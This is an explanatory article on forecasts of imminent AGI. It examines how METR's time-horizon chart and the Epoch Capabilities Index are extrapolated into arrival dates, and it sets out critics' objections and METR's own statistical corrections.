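# Forecasts of Imminent AGI: Trend Extrapolation, the Charge of Wishful Thinking, and the Record of Past Predictions

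## The dispute over imminent AGI and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive or economically valuable work. Forecasts of its arrival range from the next few years to the next century. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all shifted towards earlier dates over about five years. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. The case for such early dates relies heavily on trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it into the future. Critics doubt that these curves lead to general intelligence, and some suspect the forecasters of wishful thinking.

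In May 2025 Cade Metz of the New York Times wrote that claims of AGI's imminent arrival rest on "statistical extrapolations — and wishful thinking". Two months earlier, the Times columnist Ezra Klein had treated AGI as all but imminent on his podcast. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought Klein was too certain.

According to Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, which quotes his article at length, Metz agreed with the forecasters that AI models were improving at a consistent rate in mathematics and programming on benchmarks, the fixed sets of scored tasks researchers use to compare models. But he objected that these tests cover only a small part of what people do. People cope with a chaotic and changing world, he wrote, while machines struggle with whatever does not resemble the past. Beating humans at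 Go, a game with a small set of rules, is a long way from modelling a world limited only by the laws of physics.

Metz relied mostly on experts for support. Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, told him that today's technology is "not sufficient to get there", because predicting the next word or pixel is very different from what people do. Metz also cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which over three-quarters of respondents thought current methods were unlikely to lead to AGI. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker warned of "magical thinking" and said that a system that beats humans in one way need not beat them in others. Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher of science in Venice, argued that AI depends on the originality of the living people whose ideas it uses. Metz concluded that AGI needs at least one big idea that nobody has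 had yet. He acknowledged that the idea could come tomorrow, but thought the industry would then need years to develop it.

### The forecasters' argument

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, describes its starting point openly. It takes a chart by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of how long a software task (in skilled-human working time) a model can complete. The forecasters extend the curve, then guess what length of task would correspond to the full automation of coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) adds many refinements to this recipe, but most extrapolations towards AGI share its form:

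1. Some measure of AI has risen along a regular trend.
2. The trend will continue for long enough.
3. Some value of the measure amounts to AGI.

If all three hold, AGI arrives when the curve reaches that value. The measure can be something other than a test score. For example, the same forecasters give some weight to the revenue of AI companies, which they extrapolate until it makes up most of the world economy.

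Together, the main critics have attacked all of these premises. In *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum denied that there is any fast trend to extend and found progress "pretty slow and incremental". The contributor cited, among other evidence, the poor scores of leading models on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, two tests that people find easy. That evidence has since weakened. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series, under the test-maker's standard conditions, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Metz did not use the objection that progress is slow, which is now the hardest of the criticisms to defend.

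Marcus disputes the assumption that the trend will continue. Forecasters often appeal to scaling laws, the regularities that relate a model's performance to the data and computing power used to train it. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he calls them "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", the old rule about the number of transistors on a chip, and argues that this regularity has already begun to fade. The forecasters accept that such trends can change. The AI Futures Project expects that limits on chips, investment and energy could slow progress, and that AI's own help with AI research could speed it up. The two sides still disagree about how large each effect will be and when it will occur.

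Metz's strongest objection was to the third premise, about the threshold. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that high benchmark scores don't prove flexible competence in unfamiliar settings, which is what the term AGI originally meant. On this view, the curve could keep rising for years without AI systems ever becoming AGI. The forecasters have made concessions on this premise too. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said it was unclear what task length corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length does. Partly for that reason, two other measures were added alongside task length.

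Frosst's remark is harder to interpret. He may mean that scores will stall without a new idea, or that systems will still fall short of AGI even as scores keep rising. Rising scores would be evidence against the first claim but not the second, so anyone testing the "missing idea" objection has to ask which one a critic means. Defeating one premise shows only that this argument fails to establish a near date. AGI could still be near, and Metz's own "tomorrow" allows for a breakthrough that no one predicted from a curve.

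The charge of wishful thinking concerns why forecasters believe their premises. People can believe true things for bad reasons, so the charge doesn't imply that the premises are false. Motives matter most when forecasters have to choose a number without data. The AI Futures Project admits that only some of its model's inputs are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Its forecasters also acknowledged, in the August 2026 update, that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, except that Eli Lifland saw the output of a simplified version of the model before he set some of his values. Their guesses could therefore be biased, but finding out would require comparing them with later events.

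### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI differ a great deal. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The company's newer principles, set out in Altman's *Our principles* (2026), keep AGI as its mission but do not define the term. Surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with a sequence of narrower milestones.

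| Milestone | Condition | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems outperform humans | Most economically valuable work |
| HLMI | Machines do the work better and more cheaply than human workers | Every task |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than AI coding | Software engineering in that company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | AI research |
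| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks |

A forecast for one of these definitions does not apply to another. An Automated Coder might be useless to a hospital or a court, and the AI Futures Project's dates for "AGI" refer to the last milestone in the table. To make that milestone testable, its forecasters ask whether a system given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. HLMI also covers physical work. OpenAI's definition may or may not, because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody has specified how much "most" is or which tasks qualify. They also quote an older and weaker wording of HLMI, which requires machines to carry out most professions as well as a typical human. None of these definitions includes feeling empathy,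 one of the abilities for which Metz found no hard evidence in machines.

Forecasts can depend on a question's wording even when the target barely changes. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Much of that 69-year gap probably comes from how the survey worded the questions, since machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the AI Futures Project reports that the survey asked when all occupations would become automat*able*, which is a matter of capability.

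Loose definitions also let people announce that AGI has already arrived. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Earlier that year, Huang had made the same claim using a modest definition, an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars. R&D World reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

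Others conclude that AGI already exists by separating generality from skill. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the first large language models were general but barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. By that standard, AGI is several years old. The business professor Ethan Mollick set a higher standard in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* in November 2026. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, and judged that Anthropic's newest model "almost" met that definition. He noted that his definition leaves out work with the physical world and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

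Two people who share a definition may still be forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it enters widely used products; and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. The gaps between these dates can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software may spread much faster, as ChatGPT did when it gained 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

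The AI Futures milestones all concern capability. Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that slowed the companies down would delay the milestone without proving the forecast wrong.

### Doubling times, logarithmic scales and medians

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. The AI Futures Project published a simple model of this kind in August 2026. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast as they would be without it, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. In the model, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, since a speed-up of one means that AI makes no difference. This quantity therefore has to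 grow from 1 to 19. With Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, it reaches 16 after four doublings, or 20 months, and passes 19 after about 21 months, in the spring of 2028. With a doubling time of ten months, the wait would be twice as long.

Mistakes about the threshold change the forecast date less, as long as growth stays exponential. Kokotajlo wondered in December 2025 whether an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks of one month or of a hundred years. The second figure is 1,200 times the first, or a little over ten doublings. At the doubling time of about four months that he saw in recent models, the two thresholds would be reached about three and a half years apart.

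On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced and exponential growth appears as a straight line. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated the yearly revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. Extrapolated at that rate, revenue would reach about $1.4 trillion after three years and $100 trillion around the end of 2031. On an ordinary chart, the three-year point is near the bottom, at 1.4% of the final height. On a logarithmic chart from $20 billion to $100 trillion, it is halfway up, and the second half looks like the same amount of growth as the first, although it represents about $98 trillion of new revenue. The forecasters themselves find the exercise somewhat silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

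Most AGI forecasts spread probability over many years, but people then quote only the median, the date that the event is equally likely to fall before or after. In December 2025 Lifland gave mid-2032 as his median, apparently for the Automated Coder. He put a 10% chance on a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance on a date after 2085. His 80% interval therefore spans more than 57 years, and the median is only five years from its start. If no Automated Coder exists by the start of 2033, that alone will be weak evidence against his forecast, since he gave that outcome nearly even odds. In the first quarter of 2026 Kokotajlo moved his own median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A shift of well over a year changes the headline date substantially, but Lifland's new median is still well inside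 the range he had already thought likely.

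## Turning benchmark scores into a date

Many of these forecasts start from a chart of time horizons made by METR, a nonprofit with about 30 staff. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Wall Street investors as well as AI researchers now study the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off.

Models soon score so high on a new benchmark that it no longer distinguishes between them, and the harder benchmark that replaces it uses a different scale, so the scores can't be plotted as a single trend. METR's chart avoids this problem by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, which puts a three-second question and a thirty-hour programming project on the same scale.

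### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps of a programmer's work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take a person between a minute and 30 hours. One of these, which takes about an hour, is to work out the rules for converting data files from examples, then write a program that applies them. The last seven were machine learning research problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours. Software scores every answer.

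The team then timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average less affected by one very slow person than the ordinary mean is. Researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no timings.

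Next, each AI model attempted each task about eight times. It worked as an agent, using software that let it run commands and use tools over many steps. Each attempt counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, the team set the pass mark at a human level of performance.

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. To describe this, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0, to each model's results:

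p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time for the task. The fit supplies the other two numbers, h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β controls how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t, with natural logarithms, gives the 80% horizon:

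t = h / 4^(1/β)

In the 2025 data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a ten-hour one.

Finally, the researchers related the horizons to time by fitting a straight line to their logarithms:

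log h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope b. Kwa and colleagues obtained 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Over six years, the horizon grew from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3, nearly twelve doublings. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, so the two trend lines were almost parallel.

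The team trusted the slope more than any single model's horizon. If a set of tasks happens to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the slope barely changes.

A two-hour "time horizon" refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, and is not even on each one. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

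### The results from 2019 to November 2026

The original tasks soon became too short. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released that January, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the larger set, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Over the whole series since 2019, the doubling time was about 196 days, because progress was slower in the early years.

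METR conceded that updating the tasks without rigid selection criteria slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. This can considerably change the estimate for a single model. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and later at about three hours.

The newest models also came close to exhausting the larger set. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of the limit of its ability. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus gives 16 hours as the new high point of the graph in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

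| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Early 2026 | About 16 hours | Marcus |

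METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reportedly found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

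A doubling every 3.6 months equals tenfold growth each year. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, had already put the pace at about ten times a year, compared with 3.3 times under the original seven-month estimate. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful results) took up a sizable share of computing spending. The reported November figure shows no slowdown so far.

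### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Timing people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive. The research organisation Epoch AI instead uses existing benchmark results. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale of capability.

The idea comes from item response theory, a method for analysing human exams. A question is hard if only strong candidates answer it, and a candidate is strong if they answer hard questions. Both can therefore come out of the same table of results, without anyone timing the questions. Applied to whole benchmarks, the basic equation is:

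expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the scores at once. Not every model has to take every benchmark. If an old model took only an easy benchmark and a new model took only a hard one, a middling model that took both links them, so the scale can continue after individual benchmarks saturate. The scale's zero point and the size of one point are arbitrary, so a score on it is informative only in comparison with other scores on it.

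Epoch AI estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The earlier rate was therefore about eight points a year.

To convert ECI points into hours, forecasters compare models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives the resulting rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Horizons therefore double every four months at 15 points a year and every seven and a half months at eight points a year, close to METR's recent and original doubling times, respectively.

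The rule can also estimate horizons that METR has not measured. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about three hours in August 2025. Over the next fifteen months, at 15 points a year, the best ECI score would rise by almost 19 points. Under the rule, the horizon would double 3.75 times, growing by a factor of about 13 to roughly 40 hours in November 2026. The calculation assumes that the 50% horizon grows in step with the 80% one, as it did in METR's data.

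Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, reached a similar figure from Anthropic's version of the index. He estimates, in a figure Naam reproduces, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd's estimate probably refers to 50% success, because other figures in Naam's essay imply horizons of about six to nine hours at 80% success.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The five-point rule came from METR's measurements, so hours calculated with it will resemble METR's as long as the relationship between points and hours holds. That relationship could change above 16 hours, where METR's measurements became unreliable. The rule also assumes that five points always represent the same amount of improvement, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size.

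*BRIDGE* (2026) applies a related method to individual tasks. It infers each task's difficulty from models' results and calibrates that scale against tasks with known human times. Researchers can then estimate how long a new task would take a person without hiring anyone to do it, which could help as tasks grow too long for repeated human trials.

### From a working week to a working year

Suppose that the best model had a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about one working week, in November 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 5.6 times to reach it (2^5.6 ≈ 50). At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 20 months, until the summer of 2028. At the original seven months per doubling, it would take until early 2030.

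In the first paper, Kwa and colleagues projected that the horizon would reach one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the faster pace, it would get there in mid-2027, because one month is only two doublings from 40 hours.

But a 2,000-hour horizon is a prediction about METR-style software tasks. To call it AGI, a forecaster has to accept all of the following:

1. The starting value is right. The 40 hours come from an index and a conversion rule. If the true figure were 16 hours, the date would move back by about five months.
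2. Horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months for another 20 months, and tasks lasting a year still fit on the same scale.
3. Succeeding half the time is enough, or better reliability follows soon. With 80% horizons four to six times shorter, requiring 80% success adds seven to nine months.
4. Other cognitive work follows software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. At this pace, each factor of ten takes a year.
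5. Success at self-contained tasks with automatic scoring carries over to jobs with unclear goals, colleagues to deal with and no agreed test of success.
6. A newcomer's year is a fair measure. METR times people who do not know the project beforehand. When outside contractors fixed problems in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular maintainers. The gap is probably smaller on long tasks, since a newcomer has to learn the project only once.
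7. Tasks of a year are long enough to cover most cognitive or economically valuable work.

Some of these assumptions affect the date less than critics might expect. Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and asks about success rates of 95% or 99%. If METR's logistic curve held at those rates, with a β of 0.86, the 95% horizon would be about 30 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 200 times shorter. If reliability kept rising at the same pace, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach 2,000 hours roughly 18 and 28 months after the 50% horizon did. METR has too few tasks to measure such high success rates, so this calculation is only an illustration.

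The assumptions about other kinds of work are harder to convert into months. If AI is behind in some field but improving at the same rate as in software, its horizon there will reach a year somewhat later. If it is improving much more slowly in that field, or if the field has no tasks with a clear measure of success, a software trend doesn't give a date.

### Why the trend might continue

The strongest argument for extrapolation is that it has worked since METR first published the trend. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling every 207 days implies a time horizon of about five hours by February 2026. METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of its wide interval was five hours. By the spring, the same projection had reached about six hours, but Mythos Preview's horizon was about 16 hours, so forecasts made in 2025 by extending the trend were too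 low.

Kwa and colleagues had noticed early signs of faster growth. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, and o3 was clearly above the long-run line. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the evidence at the time rested on only six data points, so it could easily have been noise. Results from later models showed that the faster growth was real, at least on METR's tasks.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also expected too little progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set with estimated lengths of more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

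This success covers only about three doublings, from 110 minutes to 16 hours, while going from a working week to a working year would take almost six. Some of the earlier growth may also have been unusually easy. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

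The measured pace of growth also depends only modestly on METR's estimates of how long each task takes humans. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) allowed for uncertainty in those estimates and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the date by a little over four months at 3.6 months per doubling.

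Other tests show similar growth. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and found an exponential trend with a doubling time of about 70 days. This result is now weaker evidence, because OpenAI later found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The researchers also scored their own tasks for "messiness", which covers features such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau. In follow-up work outside software, METR found similar exponential trends at different levels. It would be surprising if such regular growth appeared across varied tasks by accident, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes the clarity of the trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

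The ECI adds support because it draws on many benchmarks and does not depend on human timings. Marcus cites it to calm those who saw Mythos Preview as a sudden leap, since the model was not far off the ECI's existing trend. That is a fair reply, but a new model close to the trend is also what someone extrapolating it would predict.

These measures overlap, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* identifies faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately improved their models in both fields, where software can check answers and so supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that test, too little to rule one out. The agreement between measures is therefore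 good evidence about work that is easy to check but much weaker evidence about other work.

METR examined unpublished data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

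METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress over the following twelve months. This is the most direct support for extending the line, but METR had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and was not confident in the conclusion. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Even if METR is right, twelve months at the current pace would bring only a little over three of the 5.6 doublings needed to get from a working week to a working year.

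## How far the fitted trend can be trusted

An error in a single time horizon usually moves the forecast date by a few months. An error in the doubling time matters more, because it applies to all 5.6 doublings between a working week and a working year. Critics have found problems of both kinds, and METR has found several itself.

### Few long tasks

For most of 2025, the leading models had horizons of one to four hours. Shashwat Goel counted only 14 tasks of that length in METR's original set, which The Decoder mentioned as a limitation of the test in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With so few tasks, a couple of extra successes can noticeably raise a model's horizon.

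Each model tries a task about eight times, but those attempts reveal much less than single attempts at eight different tasks would. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. METR's fitted curves would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent.

The uncertainty about individual models is correspondingly large. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that he had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

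Adding tasks that month narrowed the intervals, but a handful of tasks could still change a result. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the recalculation excluded a few machine learning research problems. Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt at one of these problems, and Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspected that the drop mostly showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

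METR argues that its intervals already allow for this. It calculates them by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts at random and measuring how much the horizon varies.

METR's follow-up study of other fields, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), also supports the trend. It found that the leading models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and software, and that those horizons were doubling every two to six months. These results make it very unlikely that 14 tasks produced the exponential trend by chance, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular rate. Models would reach a horizon of one working year in 11 months if the doubling time were two months, and in almost three years if it were six.

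The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update should ease the shortage, but they are also harder to time.

### How METR timed people

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argued that METR's data on how long people take to complete tasks are too poor to support any conclusion. METR found most of the people it timed through its employees' professional networks. For the 97 tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours, it used 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. It paid $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed, so Witkin thinks most people had a financial reason to work slowly. In METR's recordings of 50 attempts, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

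METR accepts part of this. It tells readers of its chart that the times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because it hired newcomers to each project. Other choices made the times shorter. Kwa points out that METR ignored failed attempts, some of which would have shown that a task takes longer than its listed time. METR also used the geometric mean, and the ordinary mean would have made the times about 25% longer.

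Defenders of the chart often reply that a uniform error in the task times would not change the doubling time. Witkin answers that the error probably varies with task length, because a specialist might save far more time on a long task than on a short one. In that case, real progress has been slower than the charted trend.

A rough calculation shows how much errors in METR's task times could change the doubling time. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Mythos Preview had one of about 16 hours three years later, so the horizon doubled 7.9 times, or once every 4.6 months. If METR's times for the long tasks were five times too high and its times for the short tasks were right, the horizon doubled only 5.6 times, or once every 6.4 months. But Witkin's evidence about instructions suggests the opposite error, since reading them takes up a larger share of a short task. If the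 short times were five times too high and the long ones were right, the horizon doubled every 3.5 months.

Kwa answers that task lengths in the full set differ by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would have little effect on the long-run doubling time. Over the almost twelve doublings between 2019 and 2025, a fivefold error in the lengths of the longest tasks would lengthen the doubling time by about a quarter. The recent, faster trend covers fewer doublings and depends more on the longest tasks, whose timings are the least reliable. In the task set that METR (2026) released in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from people who completed them, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. According to Kwa, his colleague Tom Cunningham warned that systematic errors in these estimates could have distorted the apparent acceleration in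 2025.

Witkin is also right that METR's intervals leave out uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, as METR acknowledged in March. METR found that 80% of individual timings were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four.

His objection about leaked answers is weaker. Of the 35 task families he could identify, 11 had public solutions that models might have memorised. But when METR removed the public tasks, most 50% horizons barely changed. The 80% horizons changed more, and most recent models did somewhat worse.

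### Corrections to the success curve

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. Its software had penalized steep slopes when fitting each model's success curve, which made the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about one month of progress at the current pace.

The shape of the curve causes a similar problem. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even these. These failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon of the best models and lowers their 80% horizon. METR tested this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed results were better.

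Errors in the human times also tend to inflate the newest models' horizons. Some tasks rank among the longest in the set partly because METR overestimated their lengths. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be without any error. It called the results very uncertain.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
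|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours | None |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours | 1.5 months |
| Corrected for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 2.3 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 2.7 months |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 hours 20 minutes | 4.2 months |

All of these values are within METR's wide interval for the model. METR therefore concluded that reasonable changes in method lower the estimate without contradicting it, and that the choice of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty.

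The delays in the table understate the problem, because METR found that these corrections had little effect on earlier models' 50% horizons, and lowering only the newest points makes the recent trend shallower. On the larger task set, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of two hours in April 2025. If Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours ten months later, the horizon doubled every four months or slightly less. If it reached only 5 hours 20 minutes, the horizon doubled about every seven months, which was METR's original rate.

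Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison shows why Lee could still question in April 2026 whether the acceleration was a statistical artefact. The best evidence on this question so far is METR's November figure of 3.6 months, which is based on longer tasks.

### The starting year

Forecasters also have to decide which years to include. METR's January table gives three doubling times, and each implies a different date for a working-year horizon. The table below starts from 40 hours in November 2026, as in the earlier calculation.

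| Models included | Doubling time | Time for 5.6 doublings | Working-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 36 months | Late 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 months | Late 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 16 months | Spring 2028 |

The slowest rate delays the date by 20 months compared with the fastest. The long-run trend would put the date later still, because this comparison starts from a value well above that trend. If horizons had followed METR's original trend, doubling every 207 days from o3's 110 minutes, the best model would have reached only about 13 hours by November 2026. The horizon would then reach a working year in early 2031.

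Changing the tasks also affects the rate. For models released since 2023, the old task set gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new one gave 131 days. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which steepened the line. Over 5.6 doublings, the 34-day difference adds up to about six months.

The latest rate is based on the models most like those to come, but a short period contains few models, so noise has more influence on the slope. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because the trend might have sped up. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 reached half of that in February. The recent rate has predicted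 2026 better than the long-run rate, which is a good reason to give it more weight in forecasts for the next year, but weaker evidence that it will last until 2028.

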